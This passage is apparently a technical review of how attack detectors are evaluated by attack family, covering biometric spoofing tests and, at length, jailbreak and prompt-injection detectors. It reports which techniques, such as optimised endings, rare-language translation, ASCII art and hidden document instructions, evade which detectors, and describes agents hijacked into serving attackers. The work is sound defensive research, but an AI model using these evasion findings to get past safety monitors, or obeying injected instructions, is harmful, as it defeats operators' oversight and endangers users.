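If any attack label counts as a detection, the winner caught 229,931 of the 250,436 attack records, or 91.8%. A detector that caught every denial-of-service record and no other attack would have caught 229,853, also 91.8%.

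Denial-of-service attacks dominate the dataset because it counts each connection as a separate case. An attacker who floods a machine with traffic opens thousands of connections, while one who breaks in with a guessed password may need only a few. Counting attacks instead of connections, as the DARPA tests did, would have given the floods far less weight.

The organisers anticipated part of the problem and gave four penalty points for labelling a remote-to-local attack as normal, but only one for labelling a probe as normal. Remote-to-local attacks were 5% of the records but accounted for about 81% of the winner's penalty points. The penalty score therefore reflected the failure on these attacks much better than accuracy did.

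### The biometric standard and its error rate per species

Biometric testers have written the breakdown by attack family into an international standard. ISO/IEC 30107-3, first published in 2017 and revised in 2023, covers the testing of detectors for presentation attacks. It groups fakes into species, which are classes of fakes that share a production method and differ only in whose face or finger they copy. A species is therefore a narrow kind of attack family.

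The standard's main error rate, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), is the miss rate for one species. If a tester makes N attempts with fakes of that species, and Rᵢ is 1 when the detector flags attempt i and 0 when it doesn't, then

APCER = 1 − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)/N

The tester calculates this separately for each species and reports the highest value as the headline figure. The false-positive rate has its own name, the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). An invented test with three species shows how much the choice of headline figure matters:

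| Species | Attempts | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photos | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Photos on a tablet | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Paper masks | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All, pooled | 500 | 21 | 4.2% |

Under the standard, the result is 30%. Pooling the attempts would give 4.2%, and averaging the three rates would give 11%. Some researchers average the pooled miss rate with the false-positive rate and call the result the average classification error rate (ACER). If this detector also flagged 2% of real faces, its ACER would be 3.1%, about a tenth of its 30% miss rate on paper masks.

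### LivDet-Face 2024

Igene, Hossain and colleagues (2024), in *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)*, ranked entries by ACER, although they acknowledge that ISO has deprecated it for industry tests. They also published the miss rates by attack type, so readers can check what the ranking hides. These are the results for the top two of the nine programs that judged still images:

| Attack type | Test images | Anonymous winner | IDLiveFace |
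|---|---|---|---|
| Video replayed on a screen | 8,510 | 3.61% | 0.01% |
| Printed photo | 3,472 | 12.72% | 2.42% |
| Projection onto a flat surface | 1,400 | 35.07% | 0% |
| Half-face cloth mask | 759 | 2.47% | 0% |
| Projection onto a 3D mask | 721 | 5.02% | 0% |
| Silicone mask | 141 | 0% | 1.42% |
| High-quality 3D mask | 111 | 3.60% | 0% |
| Bobblehead figure | 90 | 0% | 0% |
| Low-quality 3D mask | 73 | 0% | 0% |
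| Average weighted by sample count | 15,277 | 8.52% | 0.46% |
| False-positive rate | 2,235 real faces | 1.34% | 10.60% |
| ACER | | 4.93% | 5.53% |

The winner missed more than a third of the flat projections. If the organisers had used the worst type's miss rate instead of the weighted average, the winner would have scored 18.2% and IDLiveFace 6.5%, so the two would have swapped places. But IDLiveFace flagged about eight times as many real faces as the winner, which many operators would not accept. The organisers fixed every entry's threshold at 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. A fairer comparison would set each program's threshold to give the same false-positive rate.

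Miss rates varied even more in the video category. One program from West Virginia University had an average miss rate of 2.0%, but it missed 59% of silicone masks, 40% of bobbleheads and 36% of projections onto 3D masks. The average was low because screen replays and printed photos, which the program detected well, made up more than four-fifths of the fake videos. The bobblehead figure is rough because there were only 15 bobblehead videos.

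The only complete device in the competition, a camera from the company Dermalog, missed 5 of 80 fakes, all of them 3D masks (3 of 10 high-quality masks and 2 of 11 low-quality ones). The camera relies on a thermal sensor, and Igene and colleagues attribute the misses to the testers having warmed the masks to body temperature. Breaking the results down by type made this cause easier to identify, because the missed masks shared the warmth that the sensor checks for.

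### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers, submitted in January and February 2023. The algorithms used only stored photographs and videos, without special cameras or instructions for the person to move. NIST used about 20,000 attack attempts in nine categories and 21,000 genuine images or videos. It reported results for each category separately at a false-positive rate of 1%.

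The table shows the miss rates on still images for four algorithms, each of which came first on at least one type of impersonation attack. "At least" means that the algorithm was outside the top ten for that type, so its miss rate can't have been lower than tenth place:

| Attack type | ID R&D (idrnd-001) | CyberLink (cyberlink-002) | Kakao Brain (kakao-001) | STCON (stcon-001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
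| Printed or displayed photo | 0% | at least 0.8% | 0.1% | at least 0.8% |
| The same, zoomed in | 0.5% | at least 6% | 3.1% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 2% | 1% | at least 6% | 0% |
| Type 1 | 10% | 18% | 7% | 13% |
| Type 4 | 42% | 13% | at least 59% | 19% |
| Type 7 | 42% | 1.2% | 6% | at least 42% |

No algorithm was best against every type of attack. A buyer worried about people holding up photographs would probably choose the ID R&D algorithm, which missed none of these attacks, but it missed 42% of two other types. Type 4 attacks were hard for every algorithm to detect. To catch 99% of them, even the algorithm that did this best would have had to flag 20% of genuine images.

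NIST made the zoomed photographs by cropping the same 1,417 images to remove the edge of the photo or tablet and the subject's hands. Error rates rose for every algorithm. One from Alice Biometrics went from missing none to missing at least 6%, so it may have been relying on the edges and hands more than the fake face. If NIST hadn't reported the zoomed photographs in a separate row, a developer might have believed that the problem of detecting photographs was solved.

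NIST also tested detection of evasion, where the attacker wants to avoid being recognised as themselves. The test reused the impersonation attacks, since someone who looks like another person also evades recognition. CyberLink's algorithm missed 13% of the same 619 type 4 images when its task was to detect impersonation and 63% when it was to detect evasion. The purpose a detector was built for can therefore matter as much as the type of attack.

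Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, and the combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack. This resembles the 1999 DARPA finding, and for the same reason: algorithms weak on different attack types can compensate for one another's weaknesses.

NIST named only the attack types that several developers could detect well. It identified the others only by number, which is one way to address the worry that a published breakdown helps attackers. But buyers who see that an algorithm misses 42% of type 4 attacks can't judge whether their own users face that type.

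### FIDO certification

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords, uses error rates per species to decide which products pass. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), version 4.1, sorts species by attack potential, which measures how much an attack demands of the person mounting it. The underlying scheme has six factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to the product, equipment, and access to the victim's face, finger or voice. FIDO drops knowledge and access to the product because anyone can buy a phone and practise on it. The remaining factors give three levels, and an attack belongs to the highest level that any one of them reaches:

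| Level | Time | Expertise and equipment | Examples for faces | Species tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layperson, standard equipment | Printed photo, photo on a phone, simple deepfake made from one photo | 6 |
| B | Up to a week | Proficient, some specialised equipment | Paper mask, video on a screen, simple deepfake made from video | 8 |
| C | More than a week | Experts, specialised or custom equipment | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face, sophisticated deepfake | None |

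These levels grade how hard an attack is to mount, not how hard it is to detect. The winner of LivDet-Face 2024's image category missed 13% of printed photos (Level A) but none of the 141 silicone masks (Level C).

An accredited laboratory makes one fake of each species for each of 15 people, 210 fakes in total, and tries each fake ten times, so every species gets 150 attempts. The laboratory counts an attempt as a miss only if the whole system accepts it, which means the fake must get past the spoof detector and also match the victim. FIDO calls the share of attempts that succeed the impostor attack presentation accept rate. It can be lower than the spoof detector's own miss rate, because a fake that gets past the detector may still fail to match the victim.

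The limits depend on what the vendor wants certified:

- For the sensor in a phone or other sign-in device, the lower levels of certification allow a rate of up to 15% for each species, or 22 successes in 150 attempts. The higher levels allow 7%, or 10 successes.
- For remote identity checks, where someone compares a selfie with an identity document, the limit is 7% for each species, and a further limit of 4% applies to all 2,100 attempts together, or 84 successes.

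The separate and joint limits on remote checks detect different faults. A product that let through 10 attempts from each of the 14 species would meet every separate limit but exceed the joint limit, with 140 successful attempts in total. A product that let through 60 attempts from one species and none from the others would easily meet the joint limit, despite letting through 40% of the attempts from that species.

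### How the limits tightened

FIDO's requirements were once more lenient. A January 2018 working draft of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* required an acceptance rate below 20% for five of six Level A species and three of four Level B species. The remaining species at each level only had to stay below 50%. A fingerprint sensor could accept nearly half of all fakes of one Level A species and one Level B species and still pass. The rule required separate results for each species, as the standard does, but it allowed the kind of failure that separate reporting is supposed to expose.

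Version 2.0 changed the limit to 7% in August 2020. In September 2021, FIDO introduced the two tiers of 15% and 7% and raised the number of Level B species from six to eight. Under version 4.1, no species is exempt.

Adding species makes a test harder to pass even when the limit stays the same. Suppose a product's true rate is 5% for every species and attempts are independent. It would have about an 87% chance of staying within 10 successes in 150 attempts for any one species, but only about a 14% chance of doing so for all 14. For this reason, FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limits.

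### What a certificate shows

A certificate is evidence that an accredited laboratory attacked a particular product, at a fixed threshold, with 14 species of fake, and that no species succeeded more often than the limit allows. This is much more informative than a vendor's own average. But even a 7% limit leaves a determined attacker with reasonable odds. If a device allows five tries and each has a 7% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 30% of the time. At 15%, the figure is about 56%. These estimates again assume that the tries are independent. A fake that fails once may keep failing, which would lower the odds.

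The fourteen species may also vary less than a reader would expect. FIDO counts photos from two printer models as two species, so all six Level A species could in principle be photos printed on different models. FIDO guards against this by approving each laboratory's selection, and it requires the laboratory to tailor four of the eight Level B species to the product's technology.

Vendors receive the recipes for the fakes well before the test. This makes the test fair and repeatable, but certification then mostly measures performance on attacks the developer could prepare for, like the old attacks in the DARPA tests. NIST kept its attack types secret from developers to discourage tuning, although all were publicly documented. The LivDet-Face organisers withheld two attack types and most of their samples.

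The list of species also goes out of date as attacks become cheaper. The 2018 draft put 3D-printed fingerprints at Level C, which laboratories do not test. By 2025 FIDO had moved moulds from a 3D printer costing less than $500 down to Level B. Deepfake videos were added to the test at Levels A and B only in August 2023, so a product certified before then could have passed without being tested against them. The attacks a certificate covers therefore depend on its date and version as well as its level.

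The competitions have kept adding attacks. Incode (2026), an identity verification company, reports that LivDet-Face 2026 used ten attack types, including a new 3D mask with realistic skin tones. Incode won the video category with an ACER of 4.74%, while the runner-up among eleven teams had 8.94%. The 2024 winner had an ACER of 4.13%, but the two rounds used different fakes, so the figures don't show that detectors got worse. The announcement names high-quality 3D masks and skin-tone masks with hair as the hardest types but gives no miss rate for either.

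### Attacks that bypass the camera

The largest gap in these lists is the injection attack (unrelated to prompt injection), in which the attacker feeds a false image or video directly into the software without showing anything to the camera. NIST left such attacks out of its test. For remote identity checks, FIDO requires vendors to document their protections and laboratories to check the documents, but it doesn't require anyone to try an attack. According to Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* (2026), injection has become the industry's main fear, while an expert quoted there considers the detection of presentation attacks fairly mature. A product could pass on all 14 species and still be vulnerable to injection.

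Standards bodies are trying to fill the gap in injection testing. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that ETSI EN 119 461, a European standard for identity checks, already makes it mandatory. ISO began work on its own standard in 2025 and had to bring together two groups of experts who test differently. One participant explained in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025) that biometric testers estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, while information security testers ask "did I get in or not?" The second approach may suit injection better, because an attacker who finds one working injection can use software to repeat it against thousands of accounts, whereas someone with a silicone mask has to hold it up to a camera for every attempt.

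## Controlled tests of jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors by attack family

Researchers who test jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors have no agreed list of attacks like FIDO's 14 species, so each study chooses its own attack families. They have more control over the rest of the test than a biometric laboratory does, because they can rewrite one request in many forms and change one part of a detector at a time.

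### Detectors that read a model's internal state

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read the internal state of the language model they protect. Each layer of the model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, which may contain signs of harmful intent even when the wording looks innocent. For comparison, they also tested a simple filter that flags text a language model rates as very improbable.

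The detector studied most closely, MTK, holds 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half harmful. At each layer, MTK finds the benign reference prompts nearest to a new prompt and counts how many harmful ones are closer. It flags the prompt if the pattern of these counts is unusual for benign prompts.

The detectors ran on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. All four date from 2023 or early 2024 and are far weaker than the models people use in 2026. The detection rates may not carry over to newer models, because the detectors use each model's internals.

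The twelve families already differed from one another at the threshold stage. Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold so that it would flag 5% of benign prompts, first using 200 curated instructions and then about 1,000 prompts that real users had typed into a chatbot. They then checked both thresholds on other real users' prompts. For MTK on Llama 2, the results were:

| Source of the threshold | False-positive rate on real prompts | Mean detection rate over twelve families |
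|---|---|---|
| Curated instructions | 23.6% | 96.5% |
| Real users' prompts | 5.4% | 57.0% |

The curated instructions had lower scores than real prompts, so a threshold based on them was too low for real traffic. With that threshold, MTK's false-positive rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four models, while chance would rarely push it above about 9%. On Llama 2, MTK appeared to have few weak attack families at this threshold, but only because it flagged almost a quarter of harmless prompts.

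### Detection rates for the twelve families

With the threshold from real prompts, MTK's results on Llama 2 were as follows. A "templated ending" is a fixed template plus an optimised string at the end of the request:

| Attack family | Attacks | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templated endings | 500 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Optimised endings without the template | 42 | 0.914 | 42.9% |
| Translation into Zulu | 500 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
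| Automatically evolved templates | 500 | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| Requests split into parts | 500 | 0.922 | 58.4% |
| Jailbreaks collected from users | 80 | 0.981 | 96.3% |
| Prompts from the JailJudge collection | 500 | 0.895 | 54.8% |
| Refinement by another model, first method | 500 | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| Refinement by another model, second method | 50 | 0.944 | 80.0% |
| Persuasive rewording by GPT-3.5 | 19 | 0.949 | 73.7% |
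| Persuasive rewording by GPT-4 | 44 | 0.951 | 68.2% |
| Persuasive rewording by Llama 2 | 37 | 0.916 | 24.3% |
| Unweighted mean | | 0.935 | 57.0% |

The AUROCs all lie between 0.89 and 0.99, while the detection rates range from 3% to 96%. Templated endings have a higher AUROC than refinement by the first method, but MTK caught 11% of the templated endings and 77% of the refinement attacks.

MTK's detection rate for templated endings depended heavily on the exact threshold. At a false-positive rate of 5.4%, it caught 57 of the 500 attacks, and at 7.6% it caught all 500. The test used 500 benign prompts, so the two results are only 11 false alarms apart. On Llama 3, MTK caught 0.2% of the same family, and that result was much less sensitive to the threshold.

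All 500 templated endings contain essentially the same harmful request, so they are weak evidence about the whole attack family. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a second set from 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama 2, 0.7% on Llama 3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. When they removed the optimised string, MTK caught 93.5%, 96.9% and 6.7% respectively. The string therefore explains most of the misses on the two Llama models, but on Vicuna MTK missed most of the requests even without it.

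The poorly detected families varied from model to model. On Mistral, MTK detected every templated ending but only 10.8% of the evolved templates, which it had detected well on Llama 2. Other detectors had similar gaps. Of the 16 pairings of an internal-state detector with a model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more attacks where the AUROC was at least 0.85 but the detection rate was below 20%.

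With false positives capped at 1%, none of the four internal-state detectors had a mean detection rate above 41.6% on any model, and on Llama 2 all four missed every templated ending. The low-probability filter caught all 500 of these endings under the same cap. Its mean AUROC on Llama 2 was only 0.574, so someone choosing among the five detectors by AUROC would have rejected it.

### Repairing one family at the expense of others

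MTK's reference prompts come from a random draw. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test attacks the same and redrew only the reference prompts, detection of templated endings on Mistral varied from 0% to 100%. The perfect score came from the draw that MTK's developers had published. Across 50 full reruns with different random seeds, the median detection rate was 30.3%.

Random redraws can't show which reference prompts make the difference, so the researchers ran an experiment. They replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling templated endings, none of which appeared among the test attacks. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold each time and averaged the results over three sets of references:

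| Model | Templated endings, control | Templated endings, targeted | Other eleven families, control | Other eleven families, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new references fixed detection of the weak attack family but lowered detection of the others by six or seven points. On Llama 2, they fixed it without lowering detection of the others relative to the control. On Mistral, they did not improve detection of the weak family, and detection of the others collapsed.

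The mean over all twelve families on Llama 3 rises from 72.3% to 75.0%, but it doesn't show that results improved on the patched family and worsened elsewhere. Anyone who patches a detector against one family needs to test it on all the others again.

### Results by technique for products on the market

Most buyers would choose a finished product over a detector that needs access to a model's internals. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers and tested 19 of them on jailbreaks. Five of these 19 were dedicated jailbreak or prompt-injection detectors. The other 14 were general-purpose language models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, given a short instruction to label each prompt as harmful or harmless.

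The researchers started from 620 harmful and 100 benign requests, which they had written by hand or generated with a language model, and rewrote them using 13 techniques. Five techniques that rely on invented scenarios, such as role-play or false authority, share one set of prompts, so the results come in nine groups. The table gives the median system's rates, and "flagged" for benign requests means a false positive:

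| Technique | General models: harmful flagged | General models: benign flagged | Dedicated detectors: harmful flagged | Dedicated detectors: benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | 91.4% | 2.1% | 54.7% | 43.0% |
| Rare languages | 80.2% | 0% | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| Request inside code-like structures | 96.2% | 43.5% | 89.4% | 82.0% |
| Pictures of text made from characters | 10.1% | 0.5% | 43.1% | 44.0% |
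| Broken-up words | 91.0% | 0.5% | 38.4% | 51.0% |
| Nonsense endings | 90.8% | 0% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Invented scenarios (five techniques) | 85.9% | 16.8% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| Request after harmless examples | 91.7% | 0.5% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Request among harmless questions | 89.4% | 1.0% | 6.5% | 5.0% |

Most systems missed harmful requests that used ASCII art, or pictures made of text characters. The median detection rate across all 19 systems was 11.6%, and 17 of them caught less than half. The other two, LLM Guard and PIGuard, caught 100% and 90%, but they also flagged 100% and 88% of the harmless requests in the same form, so they seem to have detected the ASCII art rather than the harm.

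It is unclear how dangerous the missed character art is, because Waibl and colleagues tested whether systems flag a jailbreak, not whether the jailbreak works. If a general-purpose model misses harmful character art because it can't read it, it may also be unable to carry out the request, but a different model behind the detector might be able to read it.

### Why benign cases need the same form

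Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate of the 19 systems, catching 95.3% of jailbreaks averaged over four datasets. But it also flagged 81.9% of benign prompts, averaged over the three datasets that had any, so it would be impractical for users who often send such prompts. Its false-positive rate was 14.4% on two prompt-injection datasets, whose benign prompts are mostly ordinary text. PIGuard's false-positive rate differed even more proportionally, at 58.5% on the jailbreak datasets and 0.3% on the prompt-injection ones.

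A false-positive rate from ordinary prompts therefore reveals little about how a detector handles unusual ones. A pooled rate has the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-positive rate over all nine groups was 20.1%, but it flagged 91.9% of the harmless encoded requests. It also flagged 99.5% of the harmful encoded requests, the highest rate of any system, so it flagged nearly all encoded requests whether or not they were harmful. GPT-5.2 flagged 93.9% of the harmful encoded requests and none of the harmless ones.

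Matched benign cases show whether a detector notices harmful requests or only their unusual form, which a detection rate alone cannot reveal. They can also settle whether a detector reacts to harm or to the language, which the Zulu jailbreaks left open. The median general-purpose model flagged 80.2% of the harmful requests in rare languages and none of the harmless ones, so it apparently understood them. LLM Guard flagged 63.3% of the harmful requests and 36.4% of the harmless ones, which suggests that the language alone set off many of its flags.

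Waibl and colleagues count flagging a harmless request as an error even when the request is disguised as a jailbreak, because they want to measure the detection of harmful intent. An operator might reasonably treat encoded text as suspicious in itself, since few customers write to a chatbot in code. That reasoning fails for rare languages, whose speakers use them every day. Operators can apply their own policy if the evaluator reports both rates for each technique. Each benign rate for a single system comes from about 100 prompts, so it could be off by as much as ten points.

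### Where one family ends and another begins

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort jailbreaks into seven families by how they influence the model, such as persuasion or conflicting goals. The twelve families of Tehabsim and colleagues mostly follow the published tool or collection that supplied the prompts. The 13 techniques in BELLS-O follow the way someone rewrites the request. The same attack can therefore end up in very different places:

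| Kind of attack | Seven families by mechanism | Twelve families by source | Thirteen techniques by rewriting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare languages | Part of a family for encoding and obfuscation | A family for Zulu | A technique |
| Optimised or nonsense endings | Part of encoding and obfuscation, or a separate category for ready-made automatic attacks | Two families | A technique |
| Persuasion | A family with six subtypes | Three families, one for each model that wrote the prompts | Partly covered by false authority, one of the five invented-scenario techniques |

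Worst-family rates are not comparable across studies that divide attacks so differently. A weak result on rare languages would be the worst-family rate under the second and third schemes, but under the first it would be averaged with results on a dozen kinds of disguise.

Merging families can change which detector looks better. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested prompt-injection detectors on documents containing two kinds of hidden instruction. Sixty tried to insert harmful content, such as a scam, and 150 tried to hijack the task in some other way, such as changing the language of the answer. Two of the detectors missed the following numbers:

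| | Harmful content (60) | Task hijacking (150) | Merged (210) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 39 (65%) | 104 (69%) | 143 (68%) |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 13 (22%) | 104 (69%) | 117 (56%) |

Prompt Guard 2 was much better at one family and no better at the other, but the merged column shows only a moderate improvement. The merged rate also depends on how many attacks from each family are in the test. With 150 harmful-content instructions and 60 hijacks, and each family's miss rate unchanged, Prompt Guard 2 would miss about 35% overall instead of 56%.

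Similarly, GPT-5.2 caught about 80% of the prompts across the first six rows of the BELLS-O table, but it caught only 12% of the character pictures and at least 89% of every other form. Even those rows may be too broad. "Encoded text" covers several codes, so GPT-5-mini's 29% detection rate on it could mean that the model detects prompts in one code well and misses the rest.

Detection rates can also differ between benchmarks because the benchmarks contain different mixes of attack families. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, ran the pattern-matching part of a prompt-injection tool on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks. It caught 85.2% of the attacks in one benchmark, 55.2% in another, and 63.0% across all three. By attack type, it caught on average about 92% of explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions, 99% of attempts to extract private data, and 37% of hidden instructions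 that read like ordinary requests. Munirathinam wrote the tool, so the 37% figure is probably more informative than the higher ones.

Attack families can also overlap. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack an Italian language model in 1,364 conversations and gave most conversations several labels, for a total of 2,296 labels across seven families. If a student combined role-play with persuasion and succeeded, the success counts for both families, although only one may have mattered. The success rates for each family therefore don't isolate the effect of each technique. They range from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for attacks that build up a misleading context. The researchers also count conversations with a single technique separately, which avoids this problem but leaves fewer cases.

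Automatic labelling would make it easier to break down real traffic by attack family, but the results so far are discouraging. When Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to identify the techniques in successful jailbreaks, it found only 26% of the correct family labels on average, even with their list of families in its instructions.

The list did help GPT-5 with the simpler task of detecting jailbreak attempts. GPT-5 detected 60 of 91 successful jailbreaks (65.9%) without the list and 71 (78.0%) with it. All 91 conversations were attacks, so the test could not show whether the list also made GPT-5 flag more harmless conversations.

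The choice of boundaries between attack families matters less if an evaluator publishes results and counts for narrow families. Readers can then merge them as they like if each attack has only one label, whereas they couldn't split a figure that was already merged.

### Tests on families left out of training

A test can be new to a detector in three ways, listed here from easiest to hardest. It can use new examples from a collection the developer trained on, examples from a new collection, or an attack family that was absent from training. Only the last shows how the detector might handle a type of attack that hasn't been invented yet.

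The study by Tehabsim and colleagues gave the hardest version of the test to a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts that included none of the twelve jailbreak families. The probe separated its own reference prompts well. On Llama 2, with false positives limited to 5%, it caught an average of 70.5% of attacks across the families, but only 0.2% of the templated endings.

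A test becomes much easier once the detector has seen the attack family, as the experiment with MTK's references shows. On Llama 3, the same detector caught 0.2% of templated endings without similar reference examples and 100% with them. The test attacks were new in both cases. A developer who trained on some examples of a family and tested on others could therefore report perfect detection without knowing how well the detector works on a family it hasn't seen.

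Biswas used prompts typed directly by users to set a threshold for each of three detectors, then kept the thresholds fixed for other kinds of attack. The detectors missed 1% to 14% of jailbreak prompts, which closely resemble what their developers built them to catch, but 69% to 97% of the task-hijacking instructions inside documents.

Biswas traced part of the failure to the surrounding document. ProtectAI v2 gave harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 when they were inside a document. A detector that recognised injections should have scored the instructions inside documents higher.

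Munirathinam found an even steeper drop. One part of the tool looks for sudden changes in writing style, and it had a perfect score on a benchmark that Munirathinam had written with knowledge of what it measures. On 30 new documents in which the hidden instructions matched the surrounding style, it caught none. The whole tool, without its machine-learning classifier, caught 22 of the 30:

| Goal of the hidden instruction | Caught |
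|---|---|
| Extract data | 6 of 6 |
| Change the model's role | 6 of 6 |
| Misuse a tool | 6 of 6 |
| Override earlier instructions | 3 of 6 |
| Reveal the system's own instructions | 1 of 6 |

Detection looks weak for the last two families, but six cases are too few to tell how weak. A detector that catches 40% of a family's attacks in the long run would catch at most one of six about 23% of the time.

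A detector that can recognise attacks may still score poorly on new material if its threshold is badly set. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) trained a detector on jailbreaks and prompt injections, in text and in images, as a single harmful class. Some of the test attacks came from benchmarks they had not used in training. When they applied the detector to a language model they had not used to choose its settings, its F1 score was 0.62 on text and 0.68 on images. Adjusting only the threshold raised these scores to 0.79 and 0.98. The bad threshold explained most of the failure on images, but much of the failure on text remained after the adjustment.

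A stricter test would train the detector on all but one family and test it on the one left out, repeating this for each family. The result would depend on how the families are defined. For example, two of the twelve jailbreak families use another language model to refine the attack. A detector trained on one would probably detect the other fairly easily, so a test of detection on new methods should leave out both.

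### Whether the missed attacks would have worked

A missed attack does no damage if the model ignores it, so low detection rates would matter less if detectors mostly missed weak attacks. Two studies appear to disagree about whether that is the case.

Biswas ran the 210 hidden instructions on two small language models with no defence of their own. About 41% succeeded on the larger model. Among the attacks that ProtectAI v2 had missed, 38% succeeded, compared with 46% of those it had caught. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, 44% of the missed attacks succeeded, compared with 37% of those caught. Both differences are within the margin of error, so there is no sign that the detectors missed mainly weak attacks. ProtectAI v2 missed 64% of the attacks that worked, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 60%.

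*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) reports nearly the opposite for its own detector, which plants fake tools and fake passwords where an agent could use them and checks details such as account numbers against an approved list. Across four models, it flagged only 25.8% to 36.5% of the attempted injections. But it flagged 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini obeyed (90.7%) and all 125 that GPT-5-mini obeyed. It raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs on GPT-4o-mini.

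The counts of successful attacks should be read with caution, because another table in the same paper gives much lower rates. It puts attack success without extra defences at 10% for GPT-4o-mini and zero for GPT-5-mini, while 129 and 125 successes in 512 runs would be about 25% and 24%. The larger counts may include every case in which the agent began to follow the attacker's instructions. If so, some would count as successes because the agent had touched a trap, and the detector would catch those by definition.

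Even so, the two findings are compatible, because the detectors use different inputs. ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 classify the text before the model responds to it, so they have no information about whether the model will follow an injection. AgentShield monitors the actions the agent attempts. An agent that ignores an injection usually gives it nothing to flag, so a low detection rate over all attempts is not a flaw. On GPT-4o-mini, AgentShield flagged about 17% of the failed injection attempts.

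The share of all attacks that succeed without being flagged can be calculated for both kinds of detector. It equals the attack success rate times the miss rate among successful attacks. For ProtectAI v2 it is 0.41 × 0.64, or about 26%, and for AgentShield on GPT-4o-mini it is 12 of 512, or about 2%. The two studies used different attacks and models, so these figures don't show which detector is better.

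Breaking this figure down by family can change which weakness looks most urgent. Suppose a detector misses 90% of the successful attacks in one family, but only 2% of that family's attacks succeed. It misses 20% of the successful attacks in another family, where 60% succeed. Then 1.8% of attacks in the first family and 12% in the second succeed without being flagged. The order could reverse if the operator switched to a model against which the first family succeeded more often.

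A successful attack can also do little harm. In Biswas's tests, attacks that made the model answer in emoji succeeded every time. An evaluator who weights attack families by success rate alone would rank the emoji attacks above a scam that works a third of the time.

Biswas argues that the misses are especially dangerous because the detectors were almost certain that the missed attacks were harmless, with average scores below 0.01. These low scores seem to follow largely from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, so every missed attack had to have a score close to zero.

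### A detector with no weak group

Some breakdowns reveal no serious weakness. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a detector to identify from the log of an agent's run whether an injection took control. They grouped hijacked runs by the agent's behaviour instead of the attacker's method. The two stealthiest patterns are partial hijacks, in which the agent serves the attacker for a step or two and then returns to its task, and delayed hijacks, in which it works normally before obeying the attacker.

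An older kind of detector that looks at surface features, retrained on the same data, caught 11.1% of the partial hijacks and 17.1% of the delayed ones. DriftNet caught 98.6% and 93.2%, respectively. It flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent had resisted an injection, and 2.9% of the harmless runs with suspicious-looking content. The lower false-alarm rates show that DriftNet didn't catch more hijacks simply by flagging more runs of every kind.

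The breakdown still helped the researchers locate the remaining errors. DriftNet missed 12 hijacked runs, most of them delayed. In nine of the 12, the supposed injection contained no readable instruction, so those misses are probably faults in the benchmark.

The benchmark also limits what can be concluded from the good results. All of its runs are synthetic and come from one generator, and a simple lookup of the people and organisations in them correctly classifies runs as hijacked or safe 86% of the time. Pinjari and Saint-Germain kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks, but the training data included every hijacking pattern used in the test.

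## Difficulty as an axis of reporting

Detection rates by attack family are easy to misread if the tester put more effort into some families than others. A breakdown by difficulty can correct for this, but "difficulty" can mean an attack's cost to the attacker, its complexity, or how often detectors or people miss it. These measures can rank attacks differently. For example, the winner of LivDet-Face 2024 caught expensive silicone masks more reliably than printed photos.

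Some measures of difficulty are available before a test, while others come out of its results:

| Measure | Kind of difficulty | Can the tester fix it before the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts allowed | Cost | Yes |
| Rated time, skill and equipment, as in FIDO's levels | Cost | Yes |
| Expert hours or dollars needed to find a working attack | Cost | No, because it is a result for one system |
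| Number of techniques combined | Complexity | Yes |
| Demands rated with a written rubric | Complexity | Yes |
| Share of detectors that miss the attack | Failure | No, and it is circular if the detector under test is one of them |
| Attack success on the model without any detector | Failure of the model | Yes, before any detector runs |

### Grades taken from the results

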